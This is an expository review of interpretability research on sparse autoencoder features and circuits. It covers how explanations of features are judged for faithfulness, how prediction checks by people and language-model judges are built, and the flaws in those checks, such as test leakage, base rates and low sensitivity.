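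To find such chains, researchers substitute for part of the model a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce what the model's layers compute using a small number of active features. The interpretability company Goodfire trained several, and its *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* reports a token accuracy of 59% for the best one, which it describes as consistent with the original work. If token accuracy means agreement with the model's own top prediction, as it usually does in this research, the substitute predicts a different token about two times in five. The chains are still useful as hypotheses that researchers can test on the model itself.

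Good scores on some popular tests of SAE features are also weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own directions. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting points. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

Researchers can describe many language-model features, and they have shown that interventions on some of them work as expected. Nobody seems to have written the weights for something like the apology feature by hand and compared the result with the trained version. The most complete accounts still come from small networks that do arithmetic.

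### Matching the steps as well as the outputs

An account can match a model's outputs and be wrong about everything in between. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore begin with the kind of explanation that mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that studies networks' inner workings, ought to produce. They call an explanation valid if it meets four conditions:

- It is *model-level*: it concerns the neural network itself, and not the surrounding software that samples words, adds prompts or calls other tools.
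- It is *ontic*: it refers to things that really exist in the network. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes, but there is no aether.
- It is *causal-mechanistic*: it goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" refers to something real but leaves out the steps.
- It is *falsifiable*: it yields predictions that a test could show to be wrong.

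These conditions rule out much of what people say about features. "The feature is there to soften replies" explains the feature by its purpose, and "It fires when the model refuses" reports a correlation. Neither statement explains how the feature comes to fire. Either might still be true and useful, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't claim that other kinds of interpretability are worthless.

A valid explanation can still be false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure its truth by *explanatory faithfulness*. Suppose an explanation is detailed enough to run as a program, and that it produces the intermediate states s₁, s₂, … at successive layers. On the same input, the network produces the activations x₁, x₂, …. The explanation is explanatorily faithful, over some range of inputs, to the extent that each sᵢ closely matches xᵢ. *Behavioural* faithfulness requires only that the explanation and the network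 give the same outputs.

The difference matters for the invented apology feature, which adds a signal for the words "sorry" and "unfortunately" to a signal for unwelcome content. Someone might instead claim that the feature compares each sentence with a stored list of typical refusals and reminders. With a long enough list, this account could predict the right value for every text anyone has tried. It would still be wrong about the previous layers, which contain two separate signals and no list.

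Researchers often test an account of this kind with the theory of causal abstraction. They start with a simple algorithm they understand and try to show that the network implements it. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, they must assign groups of neurons to the algorithm's variables and show that interventions on the groups correspond systematically to interventions on the variables. For the apology feature, a researcher could run the model on "How do you spell *sorry*?" and on a refusal that doesn't contain the word, then copy the activations that supposedly carry the unwelcome-content signal from the second run into the first. If the two-signal account is correct, the feature should now fire strongly on the spelling question.

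A good explanation needs more than faithfulness. A record of every multiplication in the network would match its activations perfectly, but nobody would learn much from reading it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss this case and conclude that a good explanation must also be compact. They separately conjecture that people can understand whatever matters in a network's behaviour if they get the right explanation. They also accept that how close the match must be depends on what the explanation is for. A rough account may be enough for monitoring a model, but a safety guarantee would need a much more precise one.

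### Explanations that are hard to vary

*Evaluating Explanations* compares valid explanations by a list of virtues that make an explanation more likely to be true. Among the most important are simplicity, success on new data, and a property that the physicist David Deutsch calls being *hard to vary*. An explanation is easy to vary if its defenders can adjust it to fit whatever happens. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation E hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

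hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the data it was meant to explain, and k(E) is a measure of its complexity, such as the length of the shortest program that generates it. At a local maximum, no small edit improves the score.

Suppose the apology feature does not activate on one customer's email about parking, even though the email contains the word "sorry". A defender of the label "apologies" could amend it to "apologies, except in emails about parking". If the exception takes 40 bits to state and improves the fit by only 5 bits, the score falls by 35 bits, so the amendment is a bad one. If the exception covers thousands of emails and improves the fit by 400 bits, the score rises by 360 bits, so the original label did not maximize the score and the defender should change it.

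The formula is close to one in Wilkenfeld's account of understanding as compression. The length of the data's description given E is −log Acc(E), so a high score is equivalent to a short total description. An explanation is hard to vary, in this sense, when no small change to it would shorten that total.

SAEs do not do especially well by this standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that some SAE features contribute to the reconstruction but have little effect on what the model does afterwards. The values of these features are effectively free parameters, because a researcher could change them without worsening the account of the model's behaviour. Researchers can also add features to an SAE whenever the fit is poor, often without a clear justification.

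Two explanations that have little in common can each be a local maximum, meaning that no small edit improves its score. The formula would then give no basis for choosing between them except their scores. Those scores depend on how one measures complexity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard as an open question.

### Measuring an explanation by the proof it allows

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues found a way to measure the quality of an explanation without asking anyone whether it seems illuminating. They studied small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained to pick the largest number from a short list. The obvious way to prove such a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible list. With four places and 64 possible numbers, that means 64⁴ lists, or nearly 17 million. This proof gives an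 exact result but requires no understanding of the model.

Suppose a researcher knows that the model gives most of its attention to the largest number and then copies that number to the output. She can write a verifier V(θ, E), a program that uses her explanation E to analyse the model's weights θ and returns a minimum accuracy that the model is guaranteed to reach. The program might check how strongly the model attends to one number over another, which takes only 4,096 ordered pairs, and she can then calculate the largest error that the rest of the network could introduce. If her explanation is bad, the guaranteed accuracy will be too low to be useful, but the guarantee will still be true because the program always works from the real weights.

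Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that a good explanation improves the trade-off between two goals in proving a bound on a model's accuracy. The bound should be tight, meaning close to the true accuracy, and the proof should be compact, meaning that a computer can check it quickly. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on 151 models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful understanding led to tighter bounds.

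Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because they reward several virtues at once, but the proofs are hard to scale. Gross and colleagues found that small errors without any apparent structure built up over the course of a proof, and nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models. A proof also needs an exact statement of what the model should do, such as "output the largest number". "Fire when the writer apologises" is not exact, and it is hard to see how anyone could list or bound all the texts that contain an apology, so this standard may not even be well defined for the apology feature.

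### Two explanations of the same behaviour

Two research teams studied how small networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as S₅, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both.

Chughtai and colleagues (2023) argued that the network turns rearrangements a and b into matrices, ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by the trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹. The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, and here it is largest when c is correct. Stander and colleagues (2024) examined networks that do the same task and argued instead that neurons respond to whether a rearrangement belongs to certain blocks of the group, called cosets, and that the network combines this information to narrow down the answer. Both teams had looked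 inside their networks and supported their accounts with experiments. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that both accounts appeared valid but were inconsistent with each other, and that without agreed criteria researchers have no good reason to prefer either.

Wu and colleagues responded in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024). They found structure in the networks that both groups had missed, and used it to give a more complete account that brings the two earlier ones closer together. They then turned all three accounts into compact proofs. For S₅, the proof from their own account ran three times faster than checking every case and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they had trained. They got no useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone.

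This suggests that the two accounts conflicted because both were incomplete, and that the rebuilding and proving standards can expose a gap that weaker tests miss. The result is encouraging but limited, since more than half of the networks lacked the 95% guarantee even though the task is tiny and has an exact right answer.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues argue that the problem is general. They trained networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list and test every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several interpretations of a single circuit. When they started from algorithms instead, more than one algorithm fitted the same network, and one algorithm could fit different parts of it. All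 of these explanations passed the usual tests.

Sutter and colleagues showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that causal abstraction has a related weakness. To test whether a network carries out an algorithm, a researcher needs a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Most researchers use linear mappings, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, a sufficiently complicated mapping can match any network to any algorithm. They also demonstrated this on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The models could not complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", but a powerful enough mapping still gave them a score of 100% on the test for an algorithm that can.

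One reply is to allow only simple mappings, as most researchers do in practice. This blocks the trick with random networks. But some networks may store information in ways that no linear mapping can recover, as in the example of two properties that share one number. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers have no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping may be without first assuming something about how networks encode information. That seems right, but it is a smaller problem than it sounds, because researchers can test such assumptions separately and can at least check whether the same mapping also succeeds on an untrained network.

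Another reply is to add criteria until only one explanation remains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that choosing an SAE by the total length of its description, instead of by how few features are active at once, ensures a unique explanation. It may well be unique by that measure, but a researcher who measured length differently could arrive at another explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that every generalising network contains a unique explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers try to uncover. They borrow an argument from philosophers who believe that successful scientific theories must be at least roughly true, since their success would otherwise be a miracle. In their version, an explanation that correctly predicts the activations at every layer could be wrong about the mechanism only by a remarkable coincidence. This is a good reason to take a well-tested explanation seriously,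 but a much weaker reason to think it is unique, because two explanations can divide the same activations in different ways and both predict them. Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that such cases are common, at least in tiny networks and with the usual tests.

Méloux and colleagues themselves suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control a model. Whether this is acceptable depends on how the competing explanations differ. One researcher might say that the apology feature adds two signals, and another might describe the same sum in terms of politeness and bad news. If they predict the same result for every intervention, both can understand the feature. But if the second researcher thinks the feature gets its information from a stored list of refusals, they will disagree about what happens when someone removes the unwelcome-content signal,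 and at most one can be right. They might not discover this if they only compared the texts on which the feature fires.

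## How people and models check a feature's description

A typical SAE has tens of thousands of features, so researchers can't rebuild each one by hand as they did with curve detectors. Most features get at most a prediction check. A judge, usually another language model but sometimes a person, predicts where the feature will fire using only its description, and researchers compare the predictions with the real activations.

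A high score is often evidence that the description is accurate, but a judge can also score well because the test was easy or because the way researchers built it revealed the answers.

### Predicting the activations

The oldest of these checks for language models is simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron. It then received the description and a set of passages, and predicted the neuron's value at every token. The score is the correlation between the real values a and the predictions p, computed over all the tokens together:

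r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²],

where ā and p̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real values, and a score of 0 means that there is no linear relationship. Doubling every prediction leaves the score unchanged, so the judge doesn't need to know the neuron's scale.

A test of the apology feature might use two passages, "Sorry, no tables left" and "The soup needs salt". The feature's value is 8 on "Sorry" and 0 on the other seven words. A judge who predicts these values exactly scores 1. A second judge predicts 5 for every word of the first passage, because it might contain an apology, and 0 for every word of the second. This judge hasn't identified which word the feature fires on, but still scores 0.38.

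In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that GPT-4's average score on 400 neurons from OpenAI's release was 0.160. A judge who knew each passage's average activation, but nothing about individual words, would have scored 0.288. The test mixes a neuron's top passages with random ones, so a judge gains a lot by telling passages apart. When Chen removed the differences between passages, GPT-4's correlation was 0.143, so its predictions contained some information about individual words.

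### Sorting passages into firing and silent

Paulo and colleagues, who used language models to describe millions of SAE features, added two checks with yes-or-no answers. In detection, the judge reads a passage and decides whether the feature fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some of the words are marked, and the judge decides whether they fit the description. If the description is "apologies", the right answer is yes when "Sorry" is marked in "Sorry, we are fully booked that evening", and no when "evening" is marked. Some pipelines instead take the wrongly marked words from passages where the feature doesn't fire.

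The usual score for both is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of firing items that the judge accepts and the share of silent items that it rejects. Guessing gives a score of 0.5.

*DECODE* adds an embedding score, which doesn't need a judge. A model converts the description and the passages into lists of numbers. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen passage on which the feature fires is closer to the description than a randomly chosen passage on which it doesn't. The three scores can disagree in informative ways. For example, "the model turns down a request" might do well on detection and badly on fuzzing, because it fits the right passages without indicating which words matter.

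A low score is harder to interpret. The description might be wrong, the feature might have no single meaning, or the judge might be bad at the task. Models now write most descriptions and grade them too, so they may approve each other's mistakes. In *DECODE*, Llama 3.1 70B wrote one of three descriptions of each feature and judged all three. Yes-or-no questions probably limit favouritism better than asking a model to rate a description's quality would. *DECODE* also shows users how far the three descriptions agree, but it acknowledges that this agreement may reflect shared biases and leaves the final decision to a person.

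### Specificity and sensitivity

Two different things can go wrong with the description "apologies". The feature might fire on texts that contain no apology, or it might stay silent on texts that do contain one. *Specificity* is how reliably the described property is present when the feature fires. *Sensitivity* is how reliably the feature fires when the property is present. (Doctors use "specificity" for something else, namely how reliably a test comes back negative in people without the disease.)

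People can rate specificity by reading passages on which the feature fired and judging how well each one fits the description. Bricken and colleagues did this in *Towards Monosemanticity*, and Nick Cammarata did a similar check on a curve detector by sorting 800 image patches. Descriptions tend to fit the strongest firings best, so *DECODE* takes equal numbers of passages from four bands of activation strength.

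People can't learn anything about sensitivity from these passages, because the sample doesn't include the apologies that the feature missed. Someone has to find or write new texts with the property and run the model on them. If the apology feature doesn't activate on "I was wrong to shout at you", the result doesn't show why. The feature might detect apologies imperfectly, or it might reliably detect the word "sorry" and have the wrong label.

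Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided this ambiguity by leaving descriptions out altogether. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect 15 short passages on which the feature fires, ten of them from its strongest firings.
2. Give these to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and have it write ten new texts of the same kind.
3. Run the new texts through the model under study.
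4. Record the share of new texts on which the feature fires. This is its sensitivity.

In early trials, Tian and colleagues included automated descriptions in the prompt, and the new texts became less likely to activate the feature. After reading samples, they think this happened because the descriptions were sometimes too general. This is slight evidence against the descriptions themselves.

They applied the method to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. But of the 1,347 features whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated prediction check, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts they should have fired on, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

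To test whether the new texts were simply bad imitations, human annotators compared 102 texts with each feature's real examples, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to make the feature fire as "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83% of texts that had made it fire. They rated all 16 texts written for a different feature as unrelated or only weakly related. This seems to be convincing evidence that the new texts were not simply bad imitations, although people may miss a subtle property that the feature tracks.

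The 6% figure may not hold for features in general. Tian and colleagues excluded features that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples and features that often stopped firing on shortened passages. Of the 10,000 features they sampled, 2,061 remained. A feature for "bad news follows" might depend on a long stretch of context, in which case the study would have excluded it.

Average sensitivity also fell as the number of features in the SAE rose. This is probably partly because a narrow feature can take over some of a broader one's cases, as when a feature for algebra fires and a feature for mathematics does not. The feature for words beginning with "sta" that did not fire on "state" may be another example.

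### What happens when the feature is rare

Balanced tests use equal numbers of texts on which a feature fires and texts on which it doesn't, but most features rarely fire. Suppose a test of the apology feature has 10 texts of each kind. Using the description, the judge correctly picks 8 of the texts on which the feature fires and wrongly picks 1 of the others. The balanced accuracy is (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85, which most researchers would consider good.

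Now suppose the feature fires on 1 text in 1,000, and the judge goes through 100,000 ordinary texts with the same success and error rates.

| | Feature fires | Feature silent | Share of picked texts that fire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texts in the test | 10 | 10 | |
| Picked out by the description | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| Texts in ordinary use | 100 | 99,900 | |
| Picked out by the description | 80 | 9,990 | 0.8% |

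If the judge applies the description correctly, the sensitivity falls from 89% to about 0.8%, because only that share of the texts the description picks out would make the feature fire. The specificity stays at 80%, because it depends only on the texts where the feature fires. Someone who read "apologies" and predicted that the feature would fire on a given apology would nearly always be wrong.

A rate of 1 in 1,000 is not unusually low. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) excluded image features that fired on more than 0.1% of images as dense.

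For half of the picked texts to be correct in this example, the judge must wrongly accept no more than about 0.08% of silent texts. Testing the judge on ten silent texts can't establish an error rate that low, because a judge who wrongly accepts a quarter of all silent texts would still have about a 6% chance of getting all ten right. Researchers who want to know how a description performs in ordinary use therefore need thousands of silent texts, or at least a sample that includes the difficult ones.

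Most randomly chosen texts that don't activate a feature are easy to classify. A recipe or a football report contains no apology, no bad news for the reader and no softened refusal, so all four candidate descriptions of the apology feature correctly rule it out. Texts such as "How do you spell *sorry*?" can distinguish the descriptions, but a random sample will rarely include one.

### Choosing between two images

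Researchers have also given prediction checks to people, mostly with images. In a design that Borowski and colleagues introduced in 2021, participants saw images that made a unit fire strongly and images that made it fire as little as possible. They then saw two new images and had to choose the one that also made the unit fire strongly. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) used this design to test 80 units from each of nine models, and concluded that more capable models were not necessarily easier to interpret. Participants chose correctly 83% of the time for ResNet-50, an older type of image network, and 80% for ViT-B/32, a transformer.

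These figures may not measure how well people understood the units. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, suspected that participants could often find the right answer by elimination. If the images that barely affect a unit all show corn, and one of the two new images shows corn, the other is probably correct. Someone can work this out without any idea of what the unit responds to.

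To test this, they replaced the strongly firing images with images from the middle of the ranking (number 25,000 of 50,000), which carry little or no information about what makes the unit fire. If the task measured only understanding of the unit, participants should have scored 50%. Participants scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 participants, 2,480 trials, 95% interval 58.1% to 62.0%) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (46 participants, 1,840 trials, 95% interval 51.3% to 55.9%).

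Both baselines exceed 50%, but the difference between them is a more serious problem. ResNet-50 had looked slightly easier to interpret than ViT-B/32, but its score was 23 points above its baseline, while ViT-B/32's was more than 26 points above its own, so subtracting the baselines reverses the ranking. This correction is crude, because a participant who recognises the right answer doesn't need to eliminate the wrong one. But it is enough to show that a three-point gap between models means very little on this test.

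Gu and colleagues made the choice between images harder by pairing images that a vision model represents as similar but on which the feature behaves very differently. GPT-5.6 Terra replaced the human participants. Given only a text description, it picked the right image 59.0% to 74.1% of the time, depending on the dataset and the vision model, compared with 50% for guessing. Scores were lowest on photographs of birds and cars, where the categories are closely related and a short description can easily miss the difference between two images.

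In every setting, the judge did better with images that made the feature fire strongly than with the description. Adding images on which the feature barely fired raised accuracy by a further 1.7 to 6.9 points. Gu and colleagues attribute this gain to the contrast between the feature's presence and absence. That explanation is sensible, since people also learn what "apology" covers partly from things that don't count as one. But given the results with human participants, some of the gain could come from elimination. Giving the judge only the images that barely make the feature fire would test this.

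### Pointing at a feature and naming it

Colin and colleagues designed two other tasks with no wrong image to eliminate. They tested SAE features from six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and ViT-B, had learned from labelled photographs. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, are foundation models, which developers train for general use and then adapt to many tasks. To get comparable features, they took one photograph from each of 559 categories and, for each model, selected the three features that contributed most to how it classified the photograph. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model.

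For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image that makes it fire as strongly as possible, nine photographs on which it fires strongly, and heatmaps showing where in those photographs it fires. In the "where" task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to fire. In the "what" task, they wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers recruited about 440 people online and analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed their checks for practice, attention and time taken.

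They scored each click against a heatmap for the new photograph. Let p be the share of the photograph with lower values than the clicked point, and m the share with values below the average. The score is

- 0.5 · p/m, if the click is below the average;
- 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise.

If 70% of a photograph has values below the average and someone clicks on a point with a higher value than 85% of the photograph, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.15/0.3 = 0.75.

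Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but someone who clicks at random averages 0.75 − 0.5m, or 0.4 in this example. This average tends to be lower for features concentrated on a small area. But people did better on models with concentrated features, so the error can't explain that result.

A more serious worry is that participants might do rather well by ignoring the examples and always clicking on the main object, such as a bird. The researchers chose features that mattered for classification, and many of these probably fire on the object the model has to classify. Running the "where" task with uninformative examples, as the researchers did for the older task, would show how well this strategy works.

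The "what" task has two scores. Plausibility measures how closely a description matches the parts of the photographs where the feature fires, according to CLIP, a model that compares text with images. Plausibility scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and unrelated pairs averaged 0.19. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are. Neither score directly measures whether a description is correct. CLIP is also one of the six models under test, although six alternative scoring models gave broadly similar results. People can also agree on a mistake, for example if everyone writes "bird" for a feature that responds to pale tail feathers.

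| Model | Where (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did better than all four foundation models of about the same size on all three measures of interpretability. How well a model classified images did not predict how well people did with its features. The best predictor was how small an area the features fired in, which had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the "where" scores. This makes sense, since people can locate a feature that fires on a headlight more easily than one that fires faintly across a whole street scene.

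People's confidence did not match their accuracy. They felt most confident about DINOv2's features, but DINOv2 came last on the "where" task and on agreement, and second to last on plausibility. Across the six models, the correlation between confidence and the two "what" scores was only about 0.3. Six averages are too few to draw a conclusion from a correlation of that size, and it can't show whether the individuals who felt sure were more often wrong. The results do show that researchers can't rely on people's confidence instead of testing them.

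The "where" scores also depend on the heatmaps, which are estimates of where a feature fires. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, every model's score fell by 6 to 14 points. ViT-B still came first, so its advantage looks fairly reliable. The order of the models in the middle looks less reliable, because the rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.71, which is not statistically significant for six models.

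### Five medical experts and thirty passages

Text features have had far fewer human tests. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) report a small one from Doctolib, a French health technology company. They trained an SAE on the output of a model that helps people search medical literature. A language model then described features in terms such as "bone" or "kidney stones". Five medical experts read the descriptions and rated whether each feature would fire on a given passage, from 1 ("definitely not") to 4 ("definitely yes").

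The test used 30 features and 30 passages, and half of the passages made the feature in question fire. Bouchacourt and Brison averaged the five experts' answers, and the averages were right for 27 passages. All three errors were missed firings, so the balanced accuracy was 0.9.

The researchers drew the features at random from the 60 with the highest automated interpretability scores, so the sample did not represent the SAE as a whole. The result suggests that people can confirm what a model found on good features, but it doesn't show what share of all features are good.

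The averages for a broader selection of features were much lower. A language model that used the descriptions to predict firing had a correlation of 0.44 on the collection of texts that the SAE had learned from, and between 0.23 and 0.33 on five other collections. The experts' averaged answers had a correlation of 0.81, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the experts had better features to work with and their answers were averaged. A fair comparison would use the model's answers for the same 30 passages.

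The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If the experts wrongly accepted one in ten passages on which the feature doesn't fire, they would still judge all 15 correctly about a fifth of the time. As in the apology example, that error rate would be far too high for a feature that fires on 1 text in 1,000, because it would produce about 100 false alarms for every text on which the feature fires.

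Bouchacourt and Brison found that their fairly small model predicted firing better from a description than from example texts, with a correlation of 0.44 against 0.31. Gu and colleagues got the opposite result with images and a much more capable model. Perhaps a stronger judge can find patterns in examples that a weaker one needs spelled out. If so, the same description could look helpful or useless depending on the judge.

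### Getting the answers right without the description

The design of the image studies let participants eliminate wrong answers. Automated checks of text features have a similar flaw, which Chen measured using fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model.

The firing passages in these tests are 17 tokens long, and Neuronpedia's software cuts them so that the feature's peak falls in the middle. In 91.3% of them, the peak is on the ninth token. That token is therefore almost always marked in firing passages and almost never marked in silent ones. A rule that accepts a passage whenever the ninth token is marked, without using the description or any of the words, has a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that judged the same passages.

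The stored tests don't record which words were marked, so Chen had to rebuild the marks from the pipeline's code and infer which version of the code had produced them. If the marks in the silent passages were placed at random instead, the rule's score would drop to 0.880. But another rule, which uses only the number of marks and not their positions, scored 0.969. Silent passages had 3.6 marks on average, and firing passages had 1.9.

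Similar problems affect other pipelines. In delphi, a current open-source tool, every passage where the feature doesn't fire has a mark at the same position. The labelling model was also given 10 of each feature's 50 test passages when it wrote the description. OpenAI's simulation data list each neuron's five strongest passages first. A rule that predicts firing throughout those five and nowhere else scores 0.227, higher than GPT-4's 0.160, although GPT-4 wasn't given the order.

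The language models' scores might still reflect real use of the descriptions. Chen looked at the few passages where the position of the marks pointed to the wrong answer, 16 for each judge, and the models rarely gave that answer. They did tend to score higher on features where the number of marks revealed more about the answer, but that could also be because such features fire more sharply. A score of 0.838 can't establish that the models used the descriptions when a rule that ignores the description scores 0.979.

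A judge trained on such data may score well without relying much on the descriptions. Chen trained one small model to predict firing from descriptions and passages, and another without the descriptions. The second model reached 83% of the first one's score. The first model's score fell by 63% on passages cut at random points from ordinary web text.

On the randomly cut passages, the best rule based on position alone scored 0.015. A commercial model called Jev scored 0.331 with the correct descriptions and 0.013 when Chen swapped them for descriptions of other features. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with the correct descriptions and 0.019 with the swapped ones. Only the descriptions changed, so these drops are better evidence than a high score on the old tests. They show that the descriptions contain real information, even if the predictions are far from perfect.

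The flaw may also affect comparisons between features less than it affects the scores themselves. Features that did well with Jev on the old passages mostly did well on the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.73, and a test Chen specified in advance did not show that the flaw changed the ranking. With only 49 features and one judge, the test couldn't rule out a modest effect.

Researchers also use these scores to decide whether one SAE is better than another. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the measures in SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests for this purpose. In one measure, a language model describes randomly selected features, and a second model predicts from the descriptions whether the features will fire. When Chanin ran it five times on the same SAE, the average score was 0.839 and the results varied very little. A single run on each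 of two SAEs would reliably distinguish them even if their scores differed by only about 0.016.

Repeatability is not enough, however. Chanin also trained four slightly different versions of one kind of SAE, three times each. The description score varied so much between training runs, and between stages of the same run, that it did not reliably separate the versions. Researchers who choose between similar designs on the basis of one run each may be picking the luckier run. (The audit recommends abandoning two other measures in SAEBench, but those don't test descriptions.)

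A measure can also be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked for this by building artificial activations from known features and testing whether SAEs that recovered more of those features got higher scores. Chanin had to leave out the description score because the artificial features have no meaning in English for a model to describe. Testing that score would require features whose correct descriptions are known in advance, and nobody has a list of those for real language models.

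## Whether correct prediction of a feature amounts to understanding it

Suppose the description "apologies" passes a careful prediction check. A judge who knows nothing else about the feature correctly predicts nearly every passage on which it fires, and nothing in the test gives the answers away. It is tempting to say that the researchers now understand the feature. Written out in full, the argument would be:

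1. The description predicts where the feature fires on the tested inputs.
2. So it predicts where the feature fires on other inputs.
3. So it names the property that the feature responds to.
4. So we know what the feature does in the model.
5. So we understand the feature.

Hardly anyone would defend the argument when it is spelled out like this, but a shortened version is common. For example, someone might look up a feature's label in a database and then write that the model "used its apology feature" to answer a customer. That person has inferred what the feature does from a prediction score.

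The first line is an empirical claim, and flawed tests can make it look better supported than it is. The other four are inferences, and each can be wrong even when the line before it is true.

### From the tested texts to other texts

A description of a feature can do well in a test and badly elsewhere if the test texts are too similar. The best-known example is in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, by Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021). They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, an early language model from Google, and read the ten sentences in each collection that gave a neuron its highest values. For neuron 221 in the final layer, the top sentences from the question website Quora were questions about what songs meant. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and were mostly about historical events. Those from a collection of novels were about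 people taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases.

Other neurons behaved like neuron 221. Two annotators both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, compared with 4 of 29 sets of randomly drawn sentences. But the patterns changed with the collection of text the sentences came from, and each neuron had about 2.5 distinct patterns on average. The annotators found patterns about as often for random directions in activation space, in 27 of 33 sets.

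Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by how BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space, and sentences close together tend to be similar. The sentences furthest along any direction within one region are therefore likely to have something in common, whether or not the direction represents anything in the model. A researcher who found the song pattern and tested it on more Quora questions might well confirm it. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets.

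Their study covered neurons and random directions, with one value per sentence, so it doesn't show how often SAE features have the same problem. Some later work is probably less exposed to it. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) examined neurons that make a particular next word more likely, using a collection of texts assembled from many smaller ones. Each neuron's top passages came from at least two of these smaller collections, which makes a consistent pattern more convincing, although the illusion could still arise if a neuron reached its highest values in only one kind of text. Bouchacourt and Brison tested their SAE descriptions on five other collections of texts and found that the descriptions lost some accuracy.

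Varied texts don't help much when the cases that would reveal an error are rare. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* examines a feature in layer 29 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, that had been described as "references to coffee". The feature fires on the token "coff", so it also fires on "coffin". When the experimenters turned the feature down and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". Another feature, described in terms of Morocco, also fired on "morsel" and "morals".

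An ordinary test could easily miss this. Suppose that 2% of the passages on which the feature fires are about coffins. If a test has 100 passages and the feature fires on 50 of them, it would contain one coffin passage on average, and more than a third of such tests would contain none. Even if one did appear, the description would lead to only one wrong prediction out of 100.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that uses language models to test descriptions of features on new text. The system reads a feature's ten top passages and proposes four descriptions. For each description, it writes a new text on which the feature should fire, runs the text through the model under study, and accepts, rejects or revises the description. It first described one feature as responding to English contractions ending in "n't". The feature did not fire on "won't" or "don't", so the system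 narrowed the description to "can't". Another feature responded to locks in computer code, which keep two processes from changing the same data at once, but did not fire on "He turned the lock on the door."

Han and colleagues compared the revised descriptions with the originals from Neuronpedia's method, using ten features in each of four layers of three models. The revised descriptions were much better for writing new texts that made a feature fire. In one layer of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.67. The gain in predicting firing on existing texts was smaller. Layer averages ranged from 0.65 to 0.83 for the revised descriptions and from 0.52 to 0.70 for the originals, and one layer showed no difference. Each layer's average is rough because it covers only ten features.

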